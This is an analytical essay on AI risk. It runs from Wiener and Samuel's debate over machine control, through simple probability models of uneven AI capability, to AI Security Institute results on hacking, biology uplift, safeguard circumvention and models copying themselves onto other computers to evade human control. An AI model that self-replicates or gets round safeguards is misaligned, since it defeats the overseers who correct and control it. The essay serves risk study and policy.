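In 1960, Wiener argued that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. He was disputing a view, held by many people at the time, that a machine would always stay under its maker's control because nothing could come out of it that somebody hadn't put in. Checkers programs that learned could beat their own programmers, and people who had played against them thought they showed originality.

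He worried partly about speed. People can in principle work out what a program is doing, but perhaps not until long after it has finished. He compared them to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

He also thought that machines would pursue their goals too literally. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. If it makes 50,000 bottles a day and the owner can sell only 30,000, it will have about 3.6 million unsold bottles after six months, even though every day was a success by the program's measure. The owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production.

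Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, so its behaviour would depend on how those games were scored. Suppose a game awards a point for each enemy base destroyed and subtracts nothing for lost cities. A plan that destroys nine bases and loses ten cities would then score higher than one that destroys six bases and loses no cities.

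Neither machine has to understand bottles or cities to cause this damage. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", especially when the machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a later post on the online forum LessWrong, remarks on how strongly such passages overlap with current arguments about AI risk.

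Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, according to an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He also said that, except for an occasional malfunction, everything that comes out of the machine was put into it.

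Samuel was right that his program wanted nothing, but Wiener's examples don't depend on a machine having a will. The factory makes too many bottles because it follows its owner's instruction. Similarly, if Samuel had reversed the sign of the piece balance, his program would have learned to give its pieces away more and more skilfully. He would not have wanted that result, even though every intention in the program would have come from him.

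Wiener read too much into Samuel's defeats at checkers. They showed that Samuel could not predict his program's moves, which is a much smaller loss of control than Wiener's wording suggests. The program could only choose moves, and Samuel could switch it off. The factory owner gets into trouble because he puts a program in charge of production and doesn't check his stock for six months.

Wiener seems to have accepted that the fault in such cases lies with people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do. Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* opens with a quotation in which Wiener similarly traces the danger to "what man makes of" the machine. Samuel found it reassuring that machines get their goals from people, and in *Artificial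 Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962) he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener was not reassured, because people often state their goals badly.

### Weakness as a reassurance

Wiener had been less worried in 1952, when he argued in a paper later reviewed by Samuel (1981) that computers were at "a much lower level of organization and complexity" than people. He inferred that their dangers were not those of an independent will but merely embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings". This comes close to the claim that a machine lacks common sense and is therefore safe. Wiener had rejected it by 1960, but Samuel still thought in 1981 that the 1952 conclusion was valid and that Wiener's later fears were "largely unjustified".

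Samuel's comments also illustrate a problem with this kind of reassurance. In 1952 Wiener took comfort from a list of things computers could not do, and the list was out of date within thirty years. He denied that machines would soon translate languages or do the work of file clerks without human help, but he expected automatic factories. By 1981 handling information had become the computer's main use, while the automatic factory was late because few people in the 1950s had appreciated how much even menial factory work depends on vision.

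In 2026, Morris and colleagues suggested that a very uneven system may lack the broad competence to carry out a complex plan by itself, so it would still depend on people and would "arguably" be less likely to escape human control. But they also described a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow field but not enough common sense to use it safely. They gave no measurements for either possibility and called for research on how unevenness relates to actual harm. Two simple models help show when each view is likely to be right.

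### Harm that needs a chain of abilities

Suppose a harmful plan has three stages and fails if any of them fails. A program succeeds at the first 99 percent of the time and at the second 95 percent of the time. The third requires common sense, and it succeeds there only 5 percent of the time. If the stages are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.047

or 4.7 percent. Making the program perfect at the first two stages would raise this only to 5 percent. On this model, anyone who says that the program is safe because it lacks common sense is largely right.

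The protection can disappear quickly, though. If the program's success rate at the third stage rises to 90 percent, the plan works 85 percent of the time:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.85

The danger is eighteen times as great, although the average of the three success rates has only gone up from 66 to 95 percent.

Even the original 4.7 percent is reassuring only if the program gets few attempts. With twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.953²⁰, or about 62 percent. This calculation applies to harms that someone can attempt repeatedly without getting caught, such as breaking into a computer system by guessing at its flaws. It doesn't apply if the program fails for the same reason every time, because the attempts are not independent. STUDENT, for example, would have failed to detect that Paris and Peking were the wrong cities no matter how many times someone ran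 it.

### Harm that needs one strength

The chain model assumes the program works alone, but a person can take over the stages where it is weak. The invented numbers below are for a task that requires technical knowledge, planning and manual work.

| Who attempts it | Knowledge | Planning | Practical work | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Novice alone | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4% |
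| Novice with the model | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 77% |
| Expert alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

The model alone is harmless here because it cannot carry out the physical steps. It raises the novice's chance of success from 4 to 77 percent, because it is strong exactly where the novice is weak. The expert's chance would rise only from 73 to 77 percent. The arithmetic is the same as in the chain model, except that the chain now combines the abilities of the person and the machine. A model's lack of common sense therefore does not prevent misuse, because the person misusing it can supply the common sense.

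This requires the person to know which parts of the work to leave to the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to explain the value of this knowledge. Half the spans between the bridge's supports are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, people who rely on a model without knowing its weak spots meet them more often than they would expect from its average score. People who know the weak spots can avoid them, just as a walker who can see the supports can keep to the short spans.

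Gans, an economist, wrote about when people should adopt AI tools, not about deliberate harm, but his reasoning suggests that a careful attacker would get more from an uneven model than a careless attacker would. A better model can also be more reliable everywhere and still surprise the people who use it. Similarly, if doubling the number of supports under a bridge shortens its spans to 1 and 4 metres, a person crossing it still spends 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans.

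### Accidents caused by the weakness itself

Both models treat common sense as necessary for a harmful plan. But in Wiener's bottle factory, common sense would have prevented the harm, because a manager who saw the warehouse filling up would have stopped the machines.

Suppose an automated system carries out a badly worded instruction effectively 99 percent of the time and notices the mistake in time 5 percent of the time. If these are independent, the chance of damage is

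0.99 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.94

If the system notices the mistake 90 percent of the time, the chance of this accident falls to about 10 percent. Raising common sense from 5 to 90 percent therefore makes the accident much less likely, but in the chain model the same increase made a deliberate plan far more likely to succeed. Whether common sense makes machines safer depends on which of these risks is being judged.

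People can make accidents more likely by trusting a system too much. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model do something brilliant may overestimate how well it does everything else. People made the same inference from chess to general intelligence, but a user who makes it now may be trusting the system with a bank transfer. A model can also be dangerous because it combines a strength with a weakness, and the weakness need not involve understanding. Morris and colleagues compare a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts with another that is good at hacking but easy to talk out of its safety rules.

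### What the language gap kept in

The same reasoning can apply to the decades before transformers, although this is an inference from how the programs worked and nobody tested it at the time. Weak reading kept strong programs inside their formal domains. To pursue a plan in the outside world, SAINT or Samuel's program would have needed facts from letters, manuals or conversation. They would almost always have failed at reading these, so they could do very little harm by themselves.

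Poor language ability limited what programs could do alone, but it hardly limited the harm governments could do with them, because people could do the reading. In 1954, computers could already simulate a guided missile's flight because engineers had turned the problem into equations and knew what to do with the results. In 1960, Wiener thought that automatic machines that did not learn were "probably already in use" for push-button war.

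Language models largely removed this barrier. One model can read an instruction, look up the facts, write a program and run it, so it can do several steps that used to need a person. The safety record of earlier programs is therefore weak evidence about the safety of current ones, even where both are equally limited in some other way.

### Computer attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body set up in 2023, tests how far models can supply these links. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures are probably too low for the models of late 2026.

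In early 2024, models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level computer-security tasks, and by the time of the report they completed half. In 2025 the Institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. It also estimated the length of the tasks that models could finish half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. This length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster.

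The chain model suggests why such lengths can grow quickly. If an hour-long task is treated as six ten-minute tasks in a row, a model that completes each one half the time would finish all six less than 2 percent of the time. To finish all six half the time, it would need an 89 percent success rate on each, since 0.89⁶ is about 0.5. Improving from 50 to 89 percent on ten-minute tasks therefore extends the length of task the model can finish half the time from ten minutes to an hour.

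Attacks on real networks have many stages, and in 2026 the Institute tested models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. If every step had to work the first time, the chance of completing a chain of that length would depend heavily on small differences in reliability:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Models that score 95 and 99 percent on a test of single steps would look nearly the same, but the second would complete the whole chain almost four times as often. This comparison assumes one attempt at each step, which is too simple. An attacker who notices a failed step can try another route, while one who sets off an alarm may get no second chance. The ability to notice and repair mistakes can therefore matter more than skill at any particular step, and a test of single steps would not measure it.

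Developers can also compensate for a model's weakness without changing the model, by adding a scaffold, which is software that breaks a task into parts or gives the model tools. On SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering problems, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent over the best plain model in late 2024. The difference was smaller in the latest tests, possibly because the problems had become too easy to show it. A list of a model's weaknesses may therefore not apply to a system built around it.

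The Institute also ran simplified tests of whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, which might help a system evade human control. The success rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The Institute found no evidence that any model had tried to do this spontaneously. The tests measured ability, so they bear on Wiener's question about what a machine could do, but Samuel would have pointed out that the testers had supplied the goal.

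### Biology and the novice in the laboratory

Biology shows more clearly how knowledge differs from the rest of the chain. People with doctorates in biology averaged 38 percent on the Institute's open-ended questions. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60 percent higher, which would be about 61 percent. Models were also up to 90 percent better than experts at advising people on what had gone wrong in an experiment.

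The models were less reliable at finishing a job. In one test, they had to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary sequences in online databases, even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to complete the design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. On the chain model, this failure would matter more than the high scores for knowledge.

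The single-strength model focuses on what people can do with the same AI systems. The Institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.2, which is a success rate of 54 percent.

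After a language model writes instructions, a person still has to follow them at a laboratory bench. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had novices carry out laboratory work with or without help from language models. They found no significant benefit from the models on the trial's main measure. This is the best evidence that a model's strength in written tasks does not automatically carry over to practical work.

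The result does not prove that the models were useless, because a trial can miss real help with one step when nearly everyone lacks the skill for another. Suppose better instructions raise a novice's chance of getting the written part right from 20 to 54 percent, but only one novice in ten has the manual skill for the rest. The chance of completing everything then rises from 2 to about 5 percent. With 100 people in each group, about two would succeed in one and five in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

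The participants also used AI models from mid-2025. A newer one might explain the practical steps better or recognise a mistake from a photograph, which could strengthen the link that held the novices back. The trial therefore supports the chain model only for its participants and the AI models they used. It is much weaker evidence about novices using a 2026 model, and it provides no evidence about people who have laboratory skills but lack a specific piece of knowledge.

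Developers try to add another link to the chain by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Experts at the Institute needed 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier, but they found weaknesses in every system they tested. A safeguard that stops 95 percent of attempts would cut a plan's chance of success from 77 percent to about 4 percent. Attackers who keep trying reduce this protection, just as repeated attempts overcame the weak link in the original chain.

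### Capability thresholds

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a safety framework that names dangerous abilities and sets levels at which a model needs stronger precautions. Morris and colleagues describe these frameworks as focused on detecting peaks in ability in areas such as hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each threshold applies to a single ability, so a model can reach the one for hacking even if it plans poorly or forgets every conversation.

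This approach follows the single-strength model, and it makes sense where skilled people are ready to supply the other abilities. It would be too strict if those abilities were rare. It could also be too lenient, because a model may become more dangerous without setting a new high in any single ability. The three invented models below illustrate this. The last column assumes that a human partner takes over carrying out steps and catching mistakes, with a success rate of 0.9 at each.

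| Model | Knowledge | Carrying out steps | Catching mistakes | Success alone | Success with the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3% | 73% |
| Higher peak | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3% | 80% |
| Higher floor | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 32% | 73% |

A threshold of 0.95 for knowledge would flag the model with the higher peak, which is more useful to a human partner but no more dangerous on its own. It would miss the model with the higher floor, which is about twelve times as likely as the original to succeed on its own. Someone who tracked only the lowest ability would flag the second model but miss the first.

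Morris and colleagues therefore want developers to track both. They argue that complex attacks usually combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of a subject, so a rise in a model's general level may be an early sign that it is becoming able to carry them out. They also expect new peaks to appear more readily above a higher floor. A fall in the jaggedness index can thus be bad news, since a model becomes smoother when its weakest abilities improve. They acknowledge that peaks can surprise people too. A sudden gain at finding software flaws, for instance, might endanger banks or power grids before anyone had strengthened them.

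The argument has reached policymakers as well as model developers. Morris and colleagues cite Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who wrote about jaggedness in 2025, as one of the people who brought the term into policy discussions. Tests of single abilities are easy to repeat, but a regulator who wants to test the whole chain may need a simulated company network or a group of novices working in a laboratory.

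Strength in AI research may deserve separate treatment. Morris and colleagues point out that a system with strong coding and research skills could speed up AI development, and that a system good at learning new abilities might speed up its own. Deep Blue's skill at chess did nothing to improve its other abilities, but skill at AI research could be used to raise a weak link from 0.05 to 0.9. The time available to respond would then depend on how quickly the system, or the people using it, could make that improvement.
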